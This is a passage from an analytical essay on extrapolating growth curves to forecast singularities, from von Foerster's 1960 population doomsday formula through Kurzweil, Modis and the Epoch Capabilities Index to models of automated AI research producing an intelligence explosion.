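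Von Foerster and colleagues were serious about the policy they proposed. They reasoned that if people can cooperate well enough to escape famine, they can't rely on famine to stop population growth and will have to stop it themselves. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", by analogy with a thermostat, that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. The global birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level, and most of the world reached that point without a peoplo-stat.

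### How the formula performed

Demographers attacked the paper at once. Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that events would discredit the prediction in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Dorn was right that the prediction would fail, but the failure took far longer to show than he expected.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Error of the formula |
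|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | more than 3 times too high |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.23 | almost 12 times too high |

For most of this period the formula underestimated population. In an October 2026 essay in *Science*, reported by *Nautilus*, the economist Javier Birchenall found that the formula was consistently more accurate than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) found that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway between 1960 and the predicted doomsday in 2026. By 2010 the data no longer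 supported the model.

These checks all compared population totals, which revealed the formula's failure very late. World population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to figures in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − *t*), or about 1.6 per cent in 1963. Because real growth was faster than this, population rose above the formula's figure and stayed above it until the mid-1990s. By 1977 the formula required growth of 2 per cent and rising, while the real rate had been below its peak for more than a decade. At the start of the 2000s the required rate was about 3.7 per cent and the real rate was roughly 1.2 per cent, according to the United Nations data in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025).

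An institution that tracked only the number of people could therefore have trusted the formula for about thirty years after growth stopped accelerating, even though the growth rate gave good reason to doubt it by the late 1970s.

Since the date passed, the formula has not produced a real number, because it requires raising a negative number to a fractional power. If the exponent is rounded to 1, the formula gives a negative population.

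### Why growth left the curve

Critics pointed out early on that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This rules out an infinite population, but it does little to show when the formula would fail. The formula's doubling time did not fall to nine months until the middle of 2025, and its growth rate did not pass even a much stricter limit of 4 per cent a year until 2002. Real growth departed from the formula decades before the biological limit would have applied, for a different reason.

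People began to have fewer children, which Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, attributes to rising incomes, longer schooling and the move to cities. Von Foerster had assumed that a more capable society would use its gains to raise more surviving children. Once families stopped using them that way, growth no longer had to accelerate. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) that von Foerster's picture was right, but that it stopped being right just as he arrived at it.

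Cohen added that nobody in 1960 knew the peak was so near. That seems fair, though some relevant evidence existed. Birth rates in Europe and North America had fallen over the long run as those regions grew rich, and demographers had a theory of why. The decline didn't show in world totals because death rates were falling quickly elsewhere. The theory gave demographers a better explanation of how growth would end, but for twenty years their forecasts were less accurate than the 1960 formula, which didn't explain it at all.

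Birchenall argues that von Foerster and colleagues mistook the conditions of their own period for permanent ones. In contrast to the Charlemagne example, he says that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

### Yakovenko's re-analysis

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with far more data, using estimates from 10,000 BCE, when there were about 4.5 million people, to 2023, when there were 8.06 billion. He found that no single hyperbola fits the whole period.

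| Period | Pattern of growth | Date at which the fitted curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | Roughly exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | None |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 | Faster than exponential | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | Hyperbolic | 2030 |
| After 2000 | Slowing towards a peak | None |

The 1960 hyperbola describes about three centuries well, and its singularity date was only four years from Yakovenko's. It fits earlier centuries poorly. For the year 0 it gives about 95 million people, about half as many as Yakovenko's curve for the early period.

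Yakovenko's results also undermine the idea that the predicted date is stable. Someone in 1700 with his data and equation would have put the infinity in 3130, more than a thousand years after the 1960 formula's date of 2026. The date moved because, by his estimate, the speed of population growth quadrupled around 1693. No fit to earlier data could have predicted that change.

Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. But two quantities that both rise smoothly for three centuries can correlate without one explaining the other, so I don't consider the cause settled.

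More useful for forecasters is his derivation of the acceleration from two feedbacks. Let *F* stand for what a civilisation has accumulated in knowledge, technology and infrastructure. Population grows at a rate proportional to *F*, and *F* grows at a rate proportional to population:

d*N*/d*t* ∝ *F* × *N*  and  d*F*/d*t* ∝ *N* × *F*

Both right-hand sides contain the same product, so every gain in *N* comes with a proportional gain in *F*. Once both are large, *F* is roughly a constant multiple of *N*. Substituting this into the population equation makes *N* grow at a rate proportional to *N*², which produces the finite-time singularity.

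For the years after 2000, when 1/*N* stopped falling in a straight line, Yakovenko borrowed a method that physicists use to keep a quantity from reaching zero. Near the singularity, his formula becomes

*N* = *C*/√((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, this formula approximates the old hyperbola. Close to 2030, the added term dominates, and the predicted population peaks at 8.23 billion before falling to 5.82 billion by 2062. He suggests growth had to slow because its time scale had shrunk to roughly one human lifetime.

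The fit is good, but he chose the added term after the bend was already visible in the data, so only the forecast tests it. That forecast looks too low so far. His curve implies growth of about 0.5 per cent in 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.8 per cent. Population has probably already passed his maximum, since adding the recent increase of 69 million a year to his figure for 2023 gives about 8.27 billion in mid-2026. The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

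In 1996, another physicist, Sergei Kapitza, had proposed a formula that is also hyperbolic in the past but levels off instead of falling. Yakovenko rejects it because it does not match recent data. Before the curve bent away from the hyperbola, though, the two formulas would have looked nearly the same, even though they predict very different populations in the centuries afterwards. Forecasters could not have used the singularity in the old hyperbola to choose between them.

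### Could AI reconnect the loop?

The blogger Scott Alexander applied this history to the technological singularity in a 2019 essay, which the SSC Podcast (2019) also released as a recording. He credited most of the essay's good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

In Alexander's account, most people for most of history lived close to subsistence, so any gain in productivity soon led to a larger population. More people produced more inventions, which raised productivity again. As a result, the world economy's doubling time kept shrinking, on a trend that would have reached infinite output in the early twenty-first century. It stopped shrinking around 1960, because wealth no longer produced more people. Industry had begun using wealth to build machines, but machines such as tractors raised output without producing new inventions.

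Yakovenko's two equations show that breaking one link in the feedback between *N* and *F* is enough to remove the singularity. If *N* stays constant whatever happens to *F*, then *F* grows at a constant percentage rate, so knowledge still accumulates exponentially.

Alexander thought AI might restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. If AI systems can do research, money can buy more researchers, whose discoveries bring in more money. The AI systems would not have to be much smarter than people. *N* in the equations would count both human and AI researchers and would again grow with wealth, so hyperbolic growth could resume until it reached another bottleneck.

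He called all this very speculative, and the historical half is. He admitted that it relied on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye and dismissing many outliers. Estimates of output in the distant past also depend heavily on estimates of population, so the two trends are not independent evidence. Yakovenko's finding that the population curve changed course around 1700 makes a single path through all of history harder to believe.

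The argument about AI doesn't depend on that path. It depends on a loop in which money buys research and research brings in enough money to buy more. Both halves can be studied directly, in models of automated AI research and in tests for accelerating economic growth. But the argument shares the weakness of the 1960 formula. Automated researchers need chips, electricity and the results of slow experiments, and if one of these falls behind, the loop could weaken while total output is still rising on schedule. A forecaster would do better to watch how much progress each additional dollar of research buys than to watch total output.

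## Ray Kurzweil's growth curves and whether intelligence can be extrapolated

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has applied a method similar to the 1960 population formula to technology as a whole. He plots past progress and extends the curve to predict human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045. However, it is much less clear what to count for technology than for population.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

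### From computing per dollar to 2029 and 2045

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many instructions per second each of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers delivered per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, the points curved upwards, whereas steady exponential growth would give a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling about once a year. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

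He explained it with a small model. The computing power that a dollar buys is proportional to what people know about building computers, and computers help them to learn more. That loop alone gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, knowledge *W* grows as

d*W*/d*t* = *c* e^(*kt*) × *W*

and the growth rate, *c* e^(*kt*), rises every year. Kurzweil made a slip in solving this (the solution he printed is an exponential of *t*², which grows more slowly), but the curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential. Neither version reaches infinity at a finite date. He accepted this, and wrote that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

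A curve without a finite-time singularity can't supply a date by itself, so Kurzweil needed a threshold. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. His curve then showed when a given sum would buy that much computing power, or the power of ten billion brains:

| Computing power | For $1,000 | For one cent |
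|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2037 |
| The whole human race | 2049 | 2059 |

These dates depend little on the estimate for the brain. On Kurzweil's curve, computing power per dollar doubles about every eleven months around 2023, so a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only three years.

But a machine with the computing power of a brain is not yet a human-level AI. Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come largely from scanning brains and copying their design. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he combined the two trends and predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He put the singularity in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in one year to be about a billion times more powerful than all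 human intelligence in 2005. The choice of a billion does not follow from the curve, and by his 2001 formula, a threshold of a million would have brought the date forward by about seven years.

In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for AI to pass the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity, though he thought AI would probably pass the test sooner. He repeated the 2045 date in an MIT lecture in October 2025, and said that by then people would have merged with AI and their intelligence would expand "a millionfold", according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. His forecasts once looked extreme, but Altman declared the singularity under way nineteen years ahead of Kurzweil's date.

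In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) revisited his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book and joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. Kurzweil's singularity was forty years away in 2005 and is nineteen years away now, so the joke better fits forecasters who keep pushing their dates back. The science writer Michael Shermer distrusts anyone who predicts that the biggest event in history will happen in their own lifetime. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, and he expects medicine to keep him alive. That is a good reason to check his method carefully, but it isn't evidence against it.

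Kurzweil wrongly expected developers to copy AI software from scanned brains. They instead trained today's leading systems on enormous amounts of text and other data. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, he will still have been right about the date and the importance of hardware.

It is also odd that someone who uses the word "singularity" makes such precise predictions. Kurzweil knew the event-horizon claim and rejected it, arguing that people can still "make meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". Two of the four dates in the table fall after 2045, so they face the objection, from Yudkowsky's comparison of the three schools, that faster minds would speed up the research. Kurzweil's own essay supports this objection, since he wrote that a thousand scientists, each a thousand times smarter and faster than today's, would make a millennium of progress in a year.

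### Milestones as seen from the present

Kurzweil's other well-known charts go back billions of years. He listed major events in the history of life and technology and plotted how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line that runs down to the present. One version uses 27 milestones compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis. The last five are the Renaissance, the industrial revolution, modern physics together with cars and aeroplanes, a cluster that includes the transistor and nuclear energy, and the Internet together with the human genome.

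A line like this can appear without any acceleration, because people record recent events in finer detail than distant ones. Suppose a chronicler picks events that are each half as old as the last, from 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago. The gaps between them are 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years. Each gap is half the age of the event before it, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A chronicler who picked events the same way in 1500 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500.

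A list can show acceleration only if it applies the same standard of importance to every period, and Modis's list doesn't appear to. Every entry after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs concerns primates and then people, including one for the first orangutan. The list also groups the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik into one cluster around 1950. Counting them separately would have shown a much steeper acceleration.

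Modis's later work, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has a further problem in how it derives its milestones. Modis collected 128 milestones since the domestication of fire, 25 of them from ChatGPT, whose suggestions he checked and edited. He sorted them into time bins that become geometrically wider further back, and used the peaks as 14 "canonical" milestones. Wide bins merge old events that narrow bins would have kept apart, so the gaps between peaks will tend to shrink towards the present whatever happened in history. Modis acknowledges that such lists carry the personal biases of whoever compiles them.

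Kurzweil's defence was that he had fifteen lists from different sources. Modis objected that one of the fifteen was an average Modis himself had made of thirteen others. The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev offers a better defence. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) compares Modis's milestones with a list by the physicist Alexander Panov. Modis and Panov worked independently and shared no sources, and their lists barely match for long stretches of history. Korotayev had serious doubts about both lists until he found that almost the same formula describes them.

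This shows that the pattern isn't a quirk of Modis's choices. But it doesn't remove the bias towards recent events, because Modis and Panov were both looking back from around 2000. This objection applies much less to the chart of computing power per dollar, because Kurzweil measured each machine on the same scale.

### A hyperbola with a date of its own

Korotayev followed Panov in turning Kurzweil's vertical axis upside down. Instead of the years until the next milestone, he plotted the number of milestones per year. For Modis's list, the best fit was

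milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)^1.003

and for Panov's list it was almost the same curve with a singularity in 2027. Each accounts for about 99.9 per cent of the variation. The shape is that of the 1960 population formula, with an exponent very close to 1. Kurzweil had described the acceleration as exponential, but an exponential fits these data badly.

The corrected curve, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a specific date, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a threshold as Kurzweil did. People can also test it before that date. Korotayev's formula for Modis's list implies almost five new milestones between 2000 and 2026, each comparable to the industrial revolution, and infinitely many by 2029.

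The singularity's date depends on the last few entries, where the choice of events is most disputable, so the excellent fit over billions of years is almost no evidence about it. Moving the date by 25 years changes the time between the singularity and the milestone that includes the fall of Rome by less than 2 per cent, but for the milestone around 1950 the change is about a third. Panov calculated 2004 from his own list, while Sergey Grinchenko's earlier attempt with another list gave 1981.

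The constant in the formula is also suspicious. The imaginary chronicler who records an event at each halving of the distance to the present would find a rate of exactly 2 divided by the years remaining, with a singularity in the year of writing. Korotayev's constants are 2.1 and 1.9. His singularity dates fall a few decades after the two lists were compiled, perhaps because historians take time to recognise which events were important. Real acceleration could produce the same numbers, so we can't tell from the fit which explanation is right.

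Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in 2029. He thinks the wider pace of development has already started to slow, as population growth did, with a turning point around 1973. He and Kurzweil draw opposite conclusions from the same milestones.

### Before the bend

Modis proposes a different curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to what the process has achieved and to what remains before it reaches a ceiling. If *M* is the ceiling and *t*₀ the midpoint, the size at time *t* is

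*X* = *M* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Early on, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the formula is almost a pure exponential. The table compares an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 to the exponential it resembles at the start.

| S-curve | Matching exponential | Exponential is higher by | Growth left before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5% | 20-fold |
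| 10 | 11.1 | 11% | 10-fold |
| 13 | 14.9 | 15% | 7.7-fold |
| 25 | 33.3 | 33% | 4-fold |
| 50 | 100 | 100% | 2-fold |

Modis considers a gap of 15 per cent large enough that nobody could confuse the two curves. That is true of clean data on an ordinary scale. But Kurzweil's fitted curve for the twentieth century rises through more than fourteen powers of ten, and on a logarithmic chart covering that range, even the twofold gap at the midpoint would be only about 2 per cent of the height. The exponential also doubles fewer than three times between the 15 per cent gap and the midpoint. If the doubling time is one year, a forecaster who notices the gap as soon as it reaches 15 per cent has less than three years before growth begins to slow in absolute terms.

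The resemblance is just as much a problem for Modis. An S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 is within about 1 per cent of the one in the table when both are near 1, so nobody can infer the ceiling from early data. Modis tried to solve this by arguing that a process begins to affect society seriously at roughly 7 to 13 per cent of its ceiling, which would leave at most fourteenfold further growth. He derived that range from American oil production, Moore's law and world population, after estimating their ceilings. The range is of little use for a technology whose ceiling nobody knows.

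Some of his ceilings were also too low. His S-curve for cumulative American oil production was well past its midpoint, which implied that annual production would keep falling. Fracking later raised it to record levels. He also thought Internet use had peaked at 72 per cent of the population in the United States and would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union. More than 90 per cent of people in both places are now online.

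Modis's forecast of milestones has done better. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his earlier work, he calculated that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while his logistic curve put the next one around 2033. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he raised the number of milestones the exponential trend required to five and reported that none had appeared. In 2025 he decided that the emergence of AI in 2023 was a milestone comparable to the Internet. One milestone, ten years early, is closer to his forecast than to the exponential one. But AI had already emerged when he counted no milestones in 2024, so the result depends largely on his own judgement. He now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, and thinks it will add less complexity than AI did.

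Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. But he argues that when one flattens, another takes over, as relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits did in turn, and that the succession as a whole stays exponential. Modis answers that a succession of S-curves follows a larger S-curve, which also flattens. Kurzweil agrees, but places the limit beyond this century. They disagree about how high the larger curve rises before it flattens, and the part of the curve before the bend contains almost no information about that.

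### A singularity on a Tuesday

In February 2026 the blogger Cam Pedersen tried the whole procedure on modern data, half as a joke. His essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) uses five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the number of AI papers about "emergence", the appearance of unexpected abilities, over the previous twelve months
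- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot

He fitted a hyperbola to each measure separately. For every candidate date, he found the best-fitting hyperbola that becomes infinite on that date and recorded how well it matched the data. If a measure curves towards a singularity, the match should be best at a particular date and worse on either side. If the measure is growing in a straight line, the match keeps improving as the candidate date moves later, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is nearly straight. An analyst who overlooked this would report the last date tested as the date of the singularity.

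Of Pedersen's data series, only the count of papers about emergence had a best-fitting date, a Tuesday in 2034. He added a countdown to it with millisecond precision. When a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, he corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because the MMLU scores had no influence on the date. The Copilot data couldn't have influenced it either, because he had only two data points, and a hyperbola with two adjustable numbers goes through any two points.

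The best feature of Pedersen's method is that, unlike Kurzweil's, it can return no date at all. Pedersen's conclusion, that machines are improving at a constant rate while people are "freaking out" at an accelerating one, is weaker because whether progress looked constant depended on the units he chose. An MMLU score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it would flatten even during an intelligence explosion. He also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line there means exponential growth.

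Papers are a natural unit to count, and their number did grow at an accelerating rate. But the count measures the interest of researchers, who may be following a fashion. Pedersen concedes that the growth may flatten into a logistic curve once the excitement passes.

### Does intelligence have a unit?

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on the same choice. His curves measure calculations per second, and he then describes minds as a thousand or a million times more intelligent. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, estimates that computing capacity grew roughly ten-billion-fold over about fifty years. Few people would say that computers became ten billion times more intelligent in that period, and it isn't clear what that would mean.

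The writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researcher François Chollet both made this objection in 2017. Kelly, like Hanson before him, denied that minds can be ranked on a single scale, arguing that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities. Chollet argued that intelligence is always tied to particular problems and surroundings, so a more powerful brain doesn't make its owner proportionally more capable. If they are right, a forecaster can extrapolate chip speeds or exam results but not intelligence, because it isn't a single quantity.

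Test scores alone don't provide a good y-axis for intelligence. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains, somebody who gets six answers out of ten is not 50 per cent better at maths than somebody who gets four. Similarly, the IQ step from 85 to 100 is as long as the step from 115 to 130 because psychologists built the scale that way, not because anyone has found that the two gains in ability are equal.

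### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best current reply to this objection is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It merges 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, and assumes that a model's score follows an S-curve in the difference between them:

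expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *s* is the steepness of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks.

Suppose *s* is 1, and models A and B both take an easy test. A scores 50 per cent and B scores 88 per cent, which puts B two units above A. B and a newer model, C, then take a hard test and score 50 and 88 per cent, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although the two never took the same test. The formula also predicts that A would score about 12 per cent on the hard test and C about 98 per cent on the easy one, and Epoch could check both predictions. Because the index links tests, it can keep rising after models reach the maximum score on a single benchmark such as MMLU.

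The units are still arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, a 2025 model, at its medium setting (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*).

Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, its newsletter reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above both the earlier trend and the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the best models take about eight and a half months to gain ten points.

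The same rise in index points corresponds to different gains on different tests. On a benchmark where ten points raise a model's score from 50 to 73 per cent, the next ten raise it to 88 and another ten to 95. Each ten-point rise multiplies the odds of success on that benchmark by about 2.7, so a rise of 14 points a year multiplies them by about four each year. This factor is constant on any given benchmark and larger on steeper ones. Linear progress on the index is therefore exponential when measured in odds, and neither description is more correct. Because the scale has no meaningful zero, a score of 174 does not represent 16 per cent more intelligence than a score of 150.

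Epoch AI has some evidence that a single scale makes sense for AI models. It compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. Kelly's picture of many separate abilities might lead one to expect less agreement. But newer models usually have more computing power and better training behind them, which would raise their scores on everything even if the abilities were distinct. The correlations also cover only AI models, so they don't establish that people belong on the same scale.

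A test in November 2026 showed that models with similar scores on the index can perform quite differently on real work. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65 per cent on these tasks, 17 percentage points below Fable. No model fully met the standard on any task.

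The index is nevertheless useful for forecasting. Epoch can convert a predicted value back into expected benchmark scores and compare them with later models' scores, which nobody can do with Kurzweil's prediction of millionfold intelligence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, also proposes using the index to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Epoch cautions that the paper tested only a simple case in which the trend changes at one moment, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

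If the trend of 14 points a year continued from Fable's score, the best model would reach about 210 by mid-2029. That score would not show whether Kurzweil was right, because Epoch anchored the scale to two AI models rather than to human ability. A model that far ahead could also score close to 100 per cent on most of today's benchmarks, in which case Epoch would need harder ones to measure it.

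## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up its own research

Epoch's index shows how fast AI has been improving, but not whether the trend will hold once AI does most of the research. Predicting that requires a model of the research process. Economists developed one in the 1990s to study human inventors, and others have since adapted it to AI systems that do AI research.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used this model to argue that AI progress could soon accelerate radically. The group of 22 includes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and both companies are trying to automate AI research.

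### The growth law

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, roughly how much work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let *E* be the amount of research labour. The model assumes that

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better, because the easy improvements have already been made.

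As long as the researchers are people, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation the researchers are programs. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+ε)

where *c* is another constant, equal to *k*^λ, and ε = λ − β. The equation has the same form as the economists' equation for knowledge, with φ equal to 1 + ε.

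Growth explodes if ε is positive. Modellers usually express this condition through the ratio *r* = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Suppose the software has just doubled in quality. Ideas are now harder to find, so maintaining the same percentage rate of progress takes 2^(1/*r*) times as many researchers. Automation supplies twice as many. If *r* is 1, that is exactly enough, and growth is exponential. If *r* is 0.8, maintaining the rate takes 2.4 times as many researchers, so progress slows down. If *r* is 1.4, it takes only 1.6 times as many, so progress speeds up.

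In the explosive case the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The proof uses the same trick as for the 1960 population formula. Instead of *A*, follow *A*^(−ε), which gets smaller as *A* grows. By the chain rule it changes at a rate of −ε*A*^(−ε−1) × *cA*^(1+ε), which is simply −ε*c*. It therefore falls by the same amount every month, and it reaches zero at the time

*T*\* = 1/(ε*cA*₀^ε)

where *A*₀ is the quality of the software at the start. When *A*^(−ε) is zero, *A* is infinite. Since ε equals β(*r* − 1), any *r* above 1 produces such a date, although a value barely above 1 puts it very far away.

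### The share of research that AI already does

The second equation holds only when AI does all the research. Companies have not reached that point but are moving towards it quickly. In figures collected by Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

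Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one step after another, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come as the automated share approached 100 per cent, so a forecaster who watched that share rise steadily could still be surprised by how sharply research sped up.

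People also still have to intervene. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues concluded that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

They also estimated how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

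### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues took their value of *r* from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated it from historical data for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging over the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39 and *r* is about 1.39.

With these values, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software advances take to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.

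| Doublings | Software quality (start = 1) | Pace of progress (start = 1) | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.3 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 64 | 5.1 | 15.2 |
| 9 | 512 | 11.4 | 17.3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 25.6 | 18.3 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Infinite | 19.0 |

After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks. The formula reaches infinity about two months later. These results assume that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

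The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill give three 90 per cent credible intervals, each with a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value under their model: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values at which progress would fade.

The average λ of 1.40 is also unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that progress at most doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and *r* remains 1.39, growth still explodes, but the tenfold pace takes about 23 months to arrive instead of 17. If λ is 1 and the estimate of β is correct, *r* drops to 0.99 and growth does not explode.

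Chan and colleagues acknowledge further problems with the estimates. Companies were adding both researchers and chips during the period studied, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the chips. For example, the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones otherwise. If chips did contribute, *r* would be lower than the estimates when the stock of chips is fixed. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including these would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also had to approximate research labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, and an error in that approximation could push *r* either way.

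The assumption that *E* grows in proportion to *A* is also open to doubt. When Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) presented *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the intelligence explosion, on an online forum, a reader objected that copies of one AI are identical and share every blind spot, so running two of them is not like hiring two people. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of one talented researcher could go on to learn different things, while a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed about the first few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by copies of the same researcher would be a "groupthink factory".

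Under the growth law, this disagreement could determine whether an explosion happens. If *r* is 1.39, an explosion requires each doubling of software quality to raise research capacity as much as making the workforce 1.65 times as large would. An explosion is therefore still possible if the copies are somewhat worse than independent researchers, but not if they are much worse.

### Frictions outside the formula

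Diminishing returns are already in the equation, through β. Chan and colleagues discuss other frictions that they left out of it.

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as for running automated researchers. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. Whether they have to grow this way seems to be the most important open question about the model, and companies could help answer it with data they already have. Small experiments can mislead researchers about what works at full scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they may get better at it.

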